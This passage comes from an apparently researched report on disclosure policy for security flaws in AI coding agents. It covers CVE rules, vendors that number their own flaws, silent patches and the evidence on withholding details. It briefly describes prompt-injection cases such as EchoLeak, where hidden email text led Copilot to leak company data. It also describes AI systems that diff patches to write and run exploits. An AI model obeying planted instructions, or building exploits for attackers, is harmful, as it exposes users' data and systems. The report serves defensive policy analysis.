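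Under the CVE rules, a CNA also should not assign an identifier to a way around a defence that is "inherently imperfect", unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Anthropic's probe for hijacking attempts seems to be an inherently imperfect defence, so getting one malicious web page past it would probably not qualify for a CVE. The restriction makes some sense, since otherwise every new wording that fooled a classifier could get its own identifier.

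But an attack on an agent usually needs more than a model vulnerable to prompt injection. The harness must also let the agent reach something valuable and send it somewhere. Vendors can often fix this access, and a CVE can describe it. Microsoft's CVE for EchoLeak, where text hidden in an email could make Copilot leak company data, shows that a flaw involving prompt injection can have an entry. The three GitHub agents that Guan's team tested similarly held credentials and took input from strangers. Their vendors could reasonably have said that no CVE could describe the models' weakness, but that reason would not have applied to the access that the tools gave those models.

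Without an entry, researchers have no common name for the problem. Two teams that report similar attacks can't easily tell whether they have found the same thing, and a third team that wants to retest it has no fixed description of the model, tools and settings involved. The rules allow some flexibility by encouraging CNAs to assign an identifier to a "Vulnerability-like" issue when they can't decide, and by requiring the programme to consider new guidance if a consensus develops.

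### Vendors that number their own flaws

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. Its scope covers the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Callahan is probably an AI system, one of the "minds" that write for the site Forkast, so the exact wording deserves some caution. If the article is right, Anthropic can now assign identifiers to flaws in Claude Code, the sandbox library and its hosted services.

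Callahan treats the designation as a response to the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in other people's software. However, the stated scope covers those flaws only if Anthropic also maintains or distributes the software. The scope mostly covers Anthropic's own products, where the company has the least incentive to disclose flaws because they make it look bad.

Microsoft and Google were already CNAs for their own products, yet both have handled some agent flaws without a CVE. OpenAI can get CVEs for Codex without being a CNA, because Codex is an open-source project on GitHub, and GitHub can assign them on request. A lack of access to CVEs therefore can't explain why the dozen Codex fixes in Rapoport's review have none.

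It isn't clear that becoming a CVE Numbering Authority makes a vendor disclose more. The best evidence that it does is that a vendor must have a disclosure policy and a public page for its vulnerability information, and must answer requests. *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Flock, which makes surveillance cameras, published a disclosure policy in August 2026 and created an advisories page around the time it joined. Customers may never have got either without the programme.

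There is stronger evidence that it gives vendors more control. The CVE Program advertises "the ability to control the disclosure of vulnerability information" as a benefit of joining. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Kapko that a vendor often writes the description and sets the severity score, and may understate a flaw through ignorance or on purpose. She also thinks vendors make sensible CNAs if they keep accurate records, because they know the code and can identify the affected versions. Some CNAs are very active, but others have disclosed nothing about their own products for years.

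VulnCheck could publish its three Claude Code entries in April because Anthropic was not yet a CNA. Someone with a similar report today must give Anthropic the first chance to assign a CVE number. This rule might have prevented three false alarms, but it would also have kept the argument over CVE-2026-35022 private, at least until someone published the finding.

Anthropic was already getting CVEs for some Claude Code flaws before its designation, including one published four days earlier. A better test of its new role is whether it assigns CVEs to flaws it finds itself, which it did not do for the hostname flaw. Four months is too short to judge this, especially since some of its earlier advisories came weeks after the fix.

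In September 2026 the Board set out to write an escalation procedure for CNAs that break the rules, starting with a notice and ending with possible removal. This may make CNAs somewhat more accountable. The CVE Program could use the procedure against a vendor that violates a "must", but it would help much less with silent fixes, because the vendor has usually only declined to follow a "should", which the rules allow.

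#### The pilot for AI researchers

AI companies also find flaws in other people's software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* mentions Anthropic as a potential CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for that reason. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to these flaws for a six-month trial. The companies must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. If the software's maker is not a CNA, they must contact it and wait 72 hours before assigning a number themselves.

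An AI company that finds a flaw in a rival's agent can't assign the flaw a number if the rival is a CNA for its own products, and must leave that to the rival. The pilot may produce many more records for neglected open-source libraries, including some that agents contain, but it adds little outside scrutiny of the agents themselves. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Board confirmed in August 2026 that the pilot works within the existing rules and asked a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit.

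### Reports for flaws that CVE does not fit

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel et al., 2025) proposes a standard flaw report for general-purpose AI systems. It uses "flaw" more broadly than the CVE Program uses "vulnerability", so a report could describe unsafe behaviour as well as a security problem. The person reporting a flaw would identify the system and version, say when the flaw appeared, describe it and the policy it violates, and include enough material for others to reproduce it. The report would also cover how severe and how common the flaw is, and whom it affects. Recording how common a flaw is would help most with prompt injection, because customers learn little from a label of "affected".

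The developer would receive the report through a disclosure programme that accepts more than security flaws and protects good-faith researchers from legal action. The paper also calls for a central body to pass reports on to other developers and to companies that build on their models, since an attack on one model often works on others. Guan's team had to report much the same attack to Anthropic, Google and GitHub separately, and each company handled it differently. A shared report would at least have given all three the same facts. But the central body would hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need strong security and careful rules about who can see them.

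A more serious limitation is that the proposal depends mainly on outsiders finding flaws, so it would do little about flaws that a vendor finds and repairs itself. Anthropic already uses a method that could help, but for other people's software. It keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found, with a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but outsiders can later check the published details against it. By November 2, 2026, the company had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. The policy behind this work, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, generally doesn't cover flaws that outside researchers report to the company, which fall under a separate policy. A similar ledger for Claude Code would let Anthropic delay publishing the details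 of a repair without hiding that it had made one.

Vendors still seem unlikely to adopt a shared system soon. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reported that vendors were developing their own systems for disclosing unexpected agent behaviour, while a presidential task force discussed how AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure should share information about safety incidents. With separate systems, a researcher who finds the same flaw in three agents may have to report it three times, and each vendor can still decide alone how much to tell its customers.

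## How common unannounced fixes are, and what attackers learn from them

Only the vendors know how many agent flaws they have fixed, so the nearest measurements come from ordinary open-source software. Open-source projects publicly record each code change, or patch, with a commit message in which the developer describes it. Researchers can take a known flaw, find the patch that repaired it, and check whether the message hinted that security was involved.

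### How often fixes lack a security label

In *Learning to Catch Security Patches*, Sawadogo, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020) collected 2,879 security patches up to July 2018 from three widely used projects. They searched the patches' messages for a long list of terms, from "attack" and "exploit" to "overflow" and "infinite loop". For Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 15.21% of the messages contained none of these terms. The figure was 37.19% for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 98.78% for OpenSSL, an encryption library.

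The list of terms is generous. A message that mentions an overflow counts as a hint even if it never says that an attacker could exploit the overflow, so the share of messages that would alert an ordinary reader is probably smaller than these figures imply. The gap between projects is also enormous. Only about six of OpenSSL's 495 security patches had a message with any of the terms, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a project's developers write. Nobody should take a rate from one project and apply it to another, let alone to a company that makes AI agents. (The paper also gives the Linux and Wireshark samples as 1,398 and 986 patches in its text but reverses them in a table, a slip that probably doesn't affect the percentages.)

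The researchers found every patch in the sample through an existing public record of the flaw it repaired. The study can therefore measure how often commit messages don't mention the flaw, but not how many fixes were never announced anywhere.

PortSwigger's *Patch delays create a ‘window of opportunity’ for observant attackers* describes a North Carolina State University study of 4,377 security advisories in seven collections of open-source packages, including npm. Most packages documented their security fixes, but only 39% explicitly mentioned the security implications. Some maintainers also bundled a security fix with unrelated changes that could break users' software. This gave users a reason to delay the update, often without any sign that it was urgent.

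All of these flaws had advisories too, although some advisories appeared well after the fix, as with Claude Code. This study therefore can't measure unannounced fixes either.

Sawadogo and colleagues repeat claims from an earlier report on open-source security that 25% of open-source projects fix vulnerabilities silently, without disclosing them to any official database, and that only 9% of maintainers request a CVE after releasing a fix. They don't give the report's sample or its definition of a silent fix, and their wording leaves it unclear whether someone inspected the projects' code or asked maintainers about their habits. Even if the 25% figure is accurate, it measures the share of projects that fix vulnerabilities silently, which may differ from the share of fixes that are silent. It is too weak to support an estimate for AI agents.

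A missing CVE is also becoming a less reliable sign that a fix was kept secret. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month in 2026. GitHub used to assign a CVE within two or three days, but by August it was taking three to four weeks. Craig-Wood now releases the fix first and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the changelog. His users get a security notice without a CVE number, so a company that relies on a scanner could easily mistake the fix for an unannounced one.

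To count fixes that nobody announced, researchers would have to start from code changes instead of advisories. Sawadogo and colleagues collected 166,250 patches of unknown purpose from the three projects and trained software to recognise the security fixes among them. In a preliminary test, simple versions of the software together flagged 137,070 of Linux's 147,746 unlabelled patches, far too many for all of them to be security fixes. The finished version was much more accurate on patches whose purpose was known. But someone still has to check the flagged patches by hand, and judging whether an obscure change affected security takes expertise. No reliable rate of completely unannounced fixes exists for ordinary software, and there is even less evidence for agents.

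### Security fixes hidden among other changes

Developers who leave security out of a commit message often hope that attackers will miss the patch among all the others. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) tested this on Mozilla's Firefox 3 browser. Over about a year, Mozilla's developers added 125 security patches and 14,416 other patches to the public code, so fewer than one patch in a hundred repaired a security flaw. Mozilla made the patches public before it released them to users, and usually announced the flaws on the day of the release.

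The security patches were poorly hidden because patch descriptions often gave the number of a bug report, and Mozilla closed reports about security flaws to the public. If a patch pointed to a report that outsiders couldn't open, it was almost certainly a security fix. An observer could have identified a security patch this way on 260 of 300 days of development. Some outsiders had already noticed the pattern, and Mozilla had begun to obscure the descriptions in response.

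Barth and colleagues then asked what would happen if Mozilla hid the descriptions perfectly. They trained a standard machine-learning program on the remaining information, such as each patch's author, size, timing and the files it changed. The program's top-ranked patch was a security fix on more than a third of the days in an eight-month period. An attacker who read the top two patches every day would have known about an unreleased security fix for 148 of 229 days. The researchers describe this as a 6.4-fold increase over the exposure from users' delays in updating.

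Even an attacker who picked two patches a day at random would have gained more than two months. Security patches were rare, but finding one was useful until the next security update, and Mozilla released only twelve of those during the period.

The researchers measured how easily someone could find a security patch, but did not try to build an attack from one. The 260 days are good evidence that hiding a fix in public code worked badly in Firefox's case, but they are not a count of days on which someone could have attacked Firefox users. Firefox's silence was also temporary, since Mozilla later announced the flaws, and the researchers used those announcements to check their results.

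Later classifiers relied less on a project's bug reports. Sawadogo and colleagues built one that reads commit messages and code changes. They report that 95% of the patches it flagged were security fixes and that it found 88% of the security fixes in the test. They meant it to help defenders learn of fixes that a project had not labelled.

These results would be worse in practice, because about a third of the labelled patches they collected were security fixes, compared with fewer than one in a hundred Firefox patches. If their tests had roughly the same mix as the collection, then at the same error rates only about one in four flagged Firefox 3 patches would be a real security fix. That would still save a lot of work, since someone reading Firefox patches at random would have to read more than a hundred, on average, to find a security fix.

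Even if a project rewords a commit message to hide a security fix, the timing of its next release can reveal the fix. On average, OpenSSL released a new version seven days after a security patch, but about twenty days after other patches. Releasing quickly helps protect users, but observers can also infer from it that something in the latest changes was urgent.

### Attacks built from unannounced fixes

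AI has made this kind of search easier. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version. Bressers says finding them used to be very hard and is "very easy to do now". This is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. The gap he describes also occurs in agents, as with the Codex fix that reached users one version late.

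A Linux case from May 2026 shows that an outsider can develop an exploit from a fix alone. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found that an ordinary user could take full control of a Linux machine by combining two flaws, which became known as Dirty Frag. He and the Linux distributors had agreed to an embargo that would keep the flaws secret until May 12. But the fix for one of them entered the public code on May 5, according to Kim's analysis, which Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. Two days later, an outsider published a working exploit.

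Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that "an unrelated third party" had published details during the embargo, and described this as a leak. The third party, who uses the name SiCk, gave a different explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), a message to another security list. SiCk said the exploit came from reading the public fix, without access to Kim's work or knowledge of the embargo. SiCk can speak only for that exploit, so someone else may also have leaked information. If SiCk's account is right, the exploit would have appeared even if everyone bound by the embargo had kept quiet.

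The early publication hurt users because many of them had no patch to install. Help Net Security reported that one of the two flaws was still unpatched in the Linux kernel and that several major distributions had not yet shipped fixes.

SiCk had help from another researcher, Brad Spengler, who had already said publicly that the change resembled Copy Fail, a known Linux flaw. Readers therefore knew which patch to examine and roughly what sort of problem to look for. The case shows that a skilled person with a hint could turn a quiet fix into a working exploit within two days, but not that someone would have picked out the patch without the hint. SiCk also published the exploit as a demonstration and wasn't attacking anyone's machines.

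*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a much faster response. Anil Madhavapeddy is a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 someone privately reported a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, that could let outsiders read files they should not see. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report to August 11 and the public proposal for a fix to August 14. Madhavapeddy opened the proposal without drawing attention to it, so that other developers could review the fix. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw.

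Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes. They may well have been, but the timing is weaker evidence than it appears. Scanners have long sent requests designed to extract files from web servers, and a request that matches this flaw could also match many older ones. He doesn't report how often his site received such requests before the fix became public, so readers can't tell how unusual the ten-minute gap was. A better test would compare logs from before and after the fix was proposed, ideally on several sites, including some that don't use cohttp.

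Another reason for caution about short intervals is that automated systems search the internet constantly, so a probe that arrives soon after a fix may have nothing to do with it. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) describe a decoy they set up to imitate the gateway of Clawdbot, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. The first probes arrived within minutes, although the decoy was new and nothing in the paper connects the probes to a fix.

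A probe shows that someone, or more likely a program, tried a request, not that the attack succeeded. Madhavapeddy does not report that anyone got a file from his server this way.

Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more persuasive than the logs. He told an AI agent roughly what kind of flaw to look for, and it found several related problems in the code on its own. It also produced a working attack on a test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy maintains the code and knew where the agent should look, so an outsider might have taken longer. But the result suggests a vague description is now enough for a capable model to find the flaw. If so, a public patch reveals considerably more than an attacker needs.

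### Attacks on announced flaws

Much of the evidence on how quickly attackers work concerns flaws that someone had already announced. In these cases, attackers could read an advisory or other public account, and didn't have to pick the repair out of thousands of ordinary changes:

- Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a notebook for writing Python programs, nine hours after its advisory came out. Madhavapeddy notes that nobody had published a working example by then.
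- The equivalent interval for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, was 20 hours.
- Researchers used language models to build working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of disclosure, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also used language models hit hundreds of organisations.

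The PaperCut case also shows why these times need careful interpretation. Attackers had exploited the flaws in late August, before the disclosure, so some knew about the flaws without reading any notice. The one-day figure describes how fast researchers could catch up with them.

The most direct evidence of attackers reading patches comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16. Riley reports that Google found an AI system called exploit_agent on a server its operator had left exposed. The system used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it automatically wrote and ran an exploit. In September, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets.

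Google found the attacker's own tools, which are much stronger evidence than a few matching lines in a server log. They show that at least one criminal operator had automated patch diffing. The server also held data taken from victims, so the operator had broken into some systems. But it held other attack tools too, including scripts for guessing passwords, and Riley doesn't say which method produced the stolen data, so the number of victims who lost data through patch diffing is unknown.

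As Riley describes it, the system also depended on announcements, so it might have missed a silent fix. But the comparison itself used the code, which changes whether or not the vendor announces a repair. A silent fix would therefore still have been visible to anyone who looked, though no announcement would have prompted them to. Whether any resulting delay helps users more than a notice would is a separate question.

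Google thinks attackers may prefer repaired flaws to undiscovered ones because a patch gives a language model a limited amount of material to analyze. This is plausible, and it would also apply to unannounced patches, but attackers would first have to find each one.

One widely quoted statistic is poor evidence about either kind. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reports that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch. Madhavapeddy contrasts this with about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The change is alarming, but a negative average mostly reflects attackers who found flaws without help from a patch, so it is weak evidence of how quickly attackers read patches once those are public.

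Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment that tried to measure how much an announcement helps an attacker. Fang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, a set of 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it. The description clearly helped that model a great deal, but the test is small and two years old. The researchers also didn't test the agent with an unlabelled patch. Madhavapeddy's newer agents needed only a rough idea of the flaw, so withholding a description has probably become less useful.

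### What this means for AI agents

None of the attacks described so far used a silent fix in an AI agent. Pik knew of no public evidence of attacks on the Claude Code flaws he reviewed, though those fixes were in the changelog and so not strictly silent. These cases are too few to rule out such attacks.

Attackers are interested in agents. Fogel and Cohen's decoy received exploits written for Clawdbot's own protocol within hours, so whoever sent them had studied that agent or used tools made by someone who had. Attackers also responded quickly to a flaw in the AI software Langflow once it was public. There is no sign in either case that attackers learned of the flaw from a silent patch.

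The hostname flaw in Claude Code's sandbox most closely matches the Linux case, because Anthropic published the fix, with a message describing the bypass, before any customer could install it. An attacker who followed the library would have had a head start of at least four days on every customer, and longer on those using the stable channel. The message was also more helpful than the one-line hint that SiCk had, since it came from the developers.

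To exploit the flaw, however, an attacker who had read the message would still have had to get code running inside the sandbox of a user who had permitted a wildcard domain. A flaw in a public web server is usually an easier target because anyone can send the server a request. This may be one reason attackers would bother less with quiet fixes in an agent's sandbox, although a sandbox that guards valuable credentials could still be worth the effort.

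The evidence from open-source projects applies less well to the rest of Claude Code, which Anthropic distributes as a compiled program. Barth and colleagues note that working backward from a compiled patch is harder than working from source code. An observer would also have to separate the security fix from the dozens of other changes that can arrive in the same release. Frequent releases can make that easier if each contains fewer changes, but they also give the observer more versions to compare. AI makes it easier both to analyze compiled patches and to pick out the security fix. No one has published a measurement for a coding agent comparable to the Firefox study.

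Codex is a better candidate for such a measurement because its code and the developers' explanations are public. Researchers could mix the dozen security-relevant changes that Rapoport identified with ordinary changes from the same period, then ask reviewers who had not seen his list to pick out the security-relevant ones. This would show how well those changes were hidden, without anyone having to build an attack.

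Outsiders can usually detect a fix to a hosted agent only by noticing a change in its behaviour, as Radware did with ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An attacker who had never known about the flaw would have no reason to look for such a change. A change to a model's weights would be just as hard to see from outside. Unannounced fixes are therefore much harder to discover in hosted agents than in public code, and attackers gain less from discovering them because every customer already has the fix.

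Even if an attacker did learn of a flaw from a quiet fix and exploit it in an installed agent, investigators might not recognise it. The victim's scanner would have no entry for the flaw, and the logs might show only that the agent had contacted an unfamiliar server. Investigators who identified the flaw would still have to work out whether the attacker had learned of it from the fix or found it independently. Independent discovery is common enough to make this difficult. Claude Code's empty-list flaw, for example, was the subject of two separate reports.

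## Whether withholding details protects users

Even if attackers can find an unannounced fix, an advisory might lead many more of them to the flaw. Vendors who keep quiet usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Attackers learn about flaws from advisories.
2. Fewer attackers learn about a flaw if the patch is their only clue.
3. Users install the patch at the same speed with or without an advisory.
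4. Silence therefore reduces successful attacks.

Even if all three premises are true, withholding details protects users only from attacks that come after the fix. An advisory can also prompt customers to deal with earlier harm, such as login tokens left in a gateway's logs, and a customer who never hears of the flaw loses that chance.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out a simple model of an attacker that helps to show what is at stake. The attacker pays a fixed cost C to write or obtain an exploit, then a cost c for each of k attacks. If a fraction n of users have the flawed software and a fraction θ have patched it, a random attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). With a gain of ρ from each success, the expected profit is:

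ρkn(1 − θ) − C − ck

The total number of attacks also depends on how many attackers know about the flaw. Silence is meant to keep that number low and C high, while an advisory is meant to raise θ by giving users a reason to update. As Arora and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't show which effect is larger, so comparing them requires evidence.

### What attackers gain from an advisory

Arora and colleagues collected some of that evidence with 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic. They picked 328 flaws at random from the CVE catalogue and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days, from November 2002 to December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but unpatched, and the rest were public and patched.

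The researchers compared how attacks changed over time and estimated that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw added 0.25, although the margin of error includes zero. These results favour keeping a flaw secret, at least until there is a patch.

The other results are less stable. In one regression, patched flaws attracted slightly more attacks than public flaws without a patch. But when the researchers also accounted for the time since publication and patching, a patch appeared to prevent about 31 attacks per day. That is hard to believe because the average was below one attack per day in every category. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few frequently attacked flaws could have shifted the estimates considerably.

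A bigger problem is that the study doesn't test the argument about silence. When a vendor had patched a flaw before anyone published it, the researchers treated the patch and the publication as happening on the same day. The flaws they classed as secret had no patch, so attackers had no new code to examine, as they would after a silent fix.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used far more data for *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). Their article in the LSE Business Review describes 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor or security companies first. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and each firm faced a higher risk of a first attack. The total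 number of attacks was about the same because attacks under full disclosure also ended sooner.

This is the strongest statistical evidence for withholding details. The effect was also larger when people were reporting many other flaws, and Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers may take advantage of times when security staff are busy. But limited disclosure normally ends with a public notice. The study therefore supports giving a vendor time to prepare a patch, but provides much less evidence on whether the vendor should stay silent after releasing it.

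### What attackers learn from the patch alone

Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, argued against silent patches in a post for the security company Rapid7 (2022). He accepts that silence keeps casual attackers from learning about a flaw, since they can't take a patch apart, and calls this desirable. But it also keeps that information from people who test defences, write detection rules or schedule updates. Almost everyone who does examine patches is an exploit developer, so he concludes that a silent patch mainly informs skilled attackers who are targeting the product.

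Beardsley is probably right about who reads patches, but that alone does not show that silence causes more attacks. A skilled attacker could also read the advisory, and would learn at least as much from it as from the patch. Silence makes things worse only if the loss to defenders outweighs the benefit of excluding casual attackers. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether a notice makes users act sooner.

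The benefit of excluding casual attackers is also shrinking. Beardsley said in 2026, in SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don’t Stop Attackers*, that language models had made sophisticated exploit development much easier. An attacker who couldn't have understood a patch in 2022 may now be able to ask a model to explain it.

PentesterLab (2026), a post by the training company's founder, Louis Nyffenegger, gives a more sympathetic account of hiding fixes. Maintainers have long buried security repairs among renamed variables and reformatted code to make attackers spend longer finding the flaw, though they didn't expect to hide it forever. This worked reasonably well while people gave up after a few thousand lines, but fatigue doesn't limit how much code a language model can read.

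Nyffenegger suggests that maintainers might instead disguise the purpose of a fix, for example by presenting it as an optimisation or routine cleanup. This would mislead customers as well as attackers, and a model could still examine the code and ignore the description. His other suggestions are better, and neither requires deception. Maintainers could reorganise the code before a security release, or remove the capability an attacker needs instead of repairing one revealing line.

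Nyffenegger also describes two cases from July 2026 that count against even a brief notice. Researchers mentioned a flaw in Fastjson, a Java library, and other people produced working exploits before the researchers published the details. Much the same happened with a WordPress flaw called wp2shell. He concludes that knowing "something interesting existed was enough". It may have been, but neither case shows how quickly people would have found the flaw without a hint. Both also involve popular web software, which attackers have good reason to watch anyway.

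### Whether a notice makes anyone hurry

The premise that users update at the same speed is nearly true where updates are automatic, but it is much less plausible for a company that has pinned a version. Beardsley says he has never seen IT staff reverse-engineer a patch to decide how urgently to install it.

Mitra and Ransbotham provide indirect evidence that defenders deploy countermeasures sooner under full disclosure. They infer this because attacks ended earlier when flaws were fully disclosed. The inference is reasonable, but attackers may also have stopped because they had already reached the firms they wanted. A direct test would compare how quickly users install similar fixes with and without a security notice.

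AI could reduce the harm from silent patching if it let defenders read patches for themselves. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Sultan Alsawaf (2026), a kernel engineer at the Linux distributor CIQ, describes trying something close to this, using several Claude models to assess 481 kernel flaws. The cheaper models dismissed 214 from their catalogue data alone, then read the code changes for the other 267. More capable models examined the 63 that still looked serious and tried to refute the findings on the last 27. The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per flaw, and found no flaws that required an emergency update for everyone.

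This is encouraging, but Alsawaf started with a list of numbered flaws and links to public code. Customers looking for silent fixes in a compiled program have neither. The models also made mistakes, such as overrating the danger of two flaws at first. His experiment is therefore better evidence that defenders can use notices than that they can do without them.

Notices can also fail when there are too many of them. Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, reported that the kernel project had published 432 entries in about 31 hours, and argued that companies could no longer prioritise individual changes. Alsawaf agrees that the entries don't adequately convey real-world impact. Copy Fail was a serious flaw, but its severity score of 7.8 did little to distinguish it. Users are more likely to act quickly on a notice that describes who is affected and what could happen to them.

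Disclosure can also put pressure on vendors. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, who found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. They also cite a 2004 theoretical paper in which Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best, because a limited period of secrecy could push the vendor to finish a patch. This benefit mostly disappears once the vendor has released a fix, but it could still matter if the fix is incomplete, as OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak seems to have been.

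Vendors also have a financial reason to withhold details. A 2005 study by Telang and Wattal found that software companies lost market value when flaws in their products became public. Withholding details may still protect users, but customers have reason to ask for evidence when a vendor claims that it does.

### Linux and browser makers

For years, Linux developers fixed security bugs in public without labelling them. According to Nyffenegger, they regarded a security fix as just another fix. Labelling is difficult partly because, as Linux kernel documentation explains, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and this often isn't evident when a developer fixes it. If developers labelled only the fixes they recognised as security fixes, users might wrongly assume that they could skip the others.

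The kernel project has since become much more open about security fixes. It now assigns CVE numbers to potential security fixes as part of its normal release process and errs on the side of assigning them, which helps explain the flood that Schaumann described. But it has kept fixes and explanations somewhat separate. An earlier version of *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, said that developers preferred to release fixes as soon as they were ready, but could delay them for up to seven days on request, or 14 in exceptional cases. It also said that the security team would not publish confidential details alongside the fix without the reporter's permission.

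Many other projects use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and often allows 90 days for a fix before going public. The Dirty Frag case showed the risks of both practices. Hyunwoo Kim followed the usual Linux procedure of fixing a bug in public while discussing its impact in private, but the fix revealed the flaw. A long embargo would also have been risky, because another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim.

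Such overlaps are now common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, as saying that the kernel security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and was now receiving five to ten a day. He said most were correct, and that duplicate reports from different people arrived daily. These duplicates come from people who report bugs, so they don't prove that attackers have found the same flaws, but it would be surprising if only honest researchers were using these tools.

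Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that bugs found with AI should not go through the private security list, since they are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, the project now tells people in its documentation to treat such bugs as public. In the kernel mailing list thread *Documentation*, Peisach (2026) objects that a flaw anyone could find is different from one everyone has heard about. He points out that publicity around Dirty Frag drew attention to a flaw that had no patch.

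Peisach's objection is strongest before a fix exists, when users may be able to do little. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agrees with Torvalds about public reports but says in the same thread that publishing a full working demonstration is "not good". Developers can follow both recommendations by announcing that a bug exists without publishing a working exploit.

Browser makers have settled on a similar compromise, announcing that an update contains security fixes but withholding technical details until most users have installed it. This suits browsers because they usually update automatically, so the details need to stay private only briefly. The code is still public, however, as the Firefox study showed, and attackers can use a fix before users receive it, a problem browser makers have long called "patch gapping".

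### How far the older studies still apply

The honeypot data are more than twenty years old, and the alerts in Mitra and Ransbotham's paper date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary. Attackers are now much faster. In the honeypot study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a flaw had a patch and 40 days when it did not, while attackers tried to exploit the marimo flaw nine hours after its advisory.

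Arora and colleagues took the gap between 16 and 40 days as evidence that patches helped attackers build exploits. If they were right, the patch alone was already useful to attackers in 2003, and language models have made it more useful. In their model, AI reduces the effort an attack takes (C) whether or not the vendor publishes an advisory, so silence hinders attackers less than it used to, and it does not protect users who haven't updated.

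Some of the older findings may still favour withholding. Publication probably still attracts attackers, and if they take advantage of busy periods, the current volume of reports gives them many opportunities. These effects are unlikely to be the same size for AI agents, because anyone can connect to a honeypot, whereas an attacker usually has to reach a coding agent through text it reads or a project it opens.

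### Delaying details, limiting them and never publishing

Arguments about silence often treat three different choices as one:

- A vendor can delay the details, publishing a full account after users have had time to update.
- It can publish a notice without technical detail, naming the affected versions, the possible harm and the remedy but leaving out how the attack works.
- It can never publish anything about the flaw.

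For installed agents, the evidence best supports publishing a notice on the day of the release and the details a short time later. The notice gives people with pinned versions a reason to update, and the delay keeps casual attackers from getting a ready-made explanation of the flaw. The Fastjson and WordPress cases suggest that even a brief notice may help attackers. That risk is mainly in the period before users update, which the notice should help to shorten, whereas silence leaves some users exposed for as long as they keep the old version.

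Delaying an advisory achieves little once public code already explains the flaw. With the hostname flaw, Anthropic gave attackers the technical detail without notifying customers, which is close to the reverse of what the evidence supports.

Vendors should also be careful about giving some customers patches early. Broadcom, which owns the Spring software framework, announced in June 2026 that paying customers would get certain security patches before other users. Beardsley objects that well-funded attackers can also buy a subscription, then use the patches to attack users who are still waiting for them.

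Beardsley does accept a delay of a few days to two weeks for products with small, tightly controlled groups of users, nearly all of whom update automatically within hours. Claude Code as a whole doesn't fit this description, because some copies update late or only by hand. A company that runs its own agent on a few centrally managed machines might qualify.

Beardsley makes the same exception for hosted products, because customers have no update to install. A hosted vendor can reasonably keep quiet while it repairs its own servers. His reasoning is weaker once the repair is finished, because customers may still have to investigate what happened before it, as with the gaps in Copilot's audit log.

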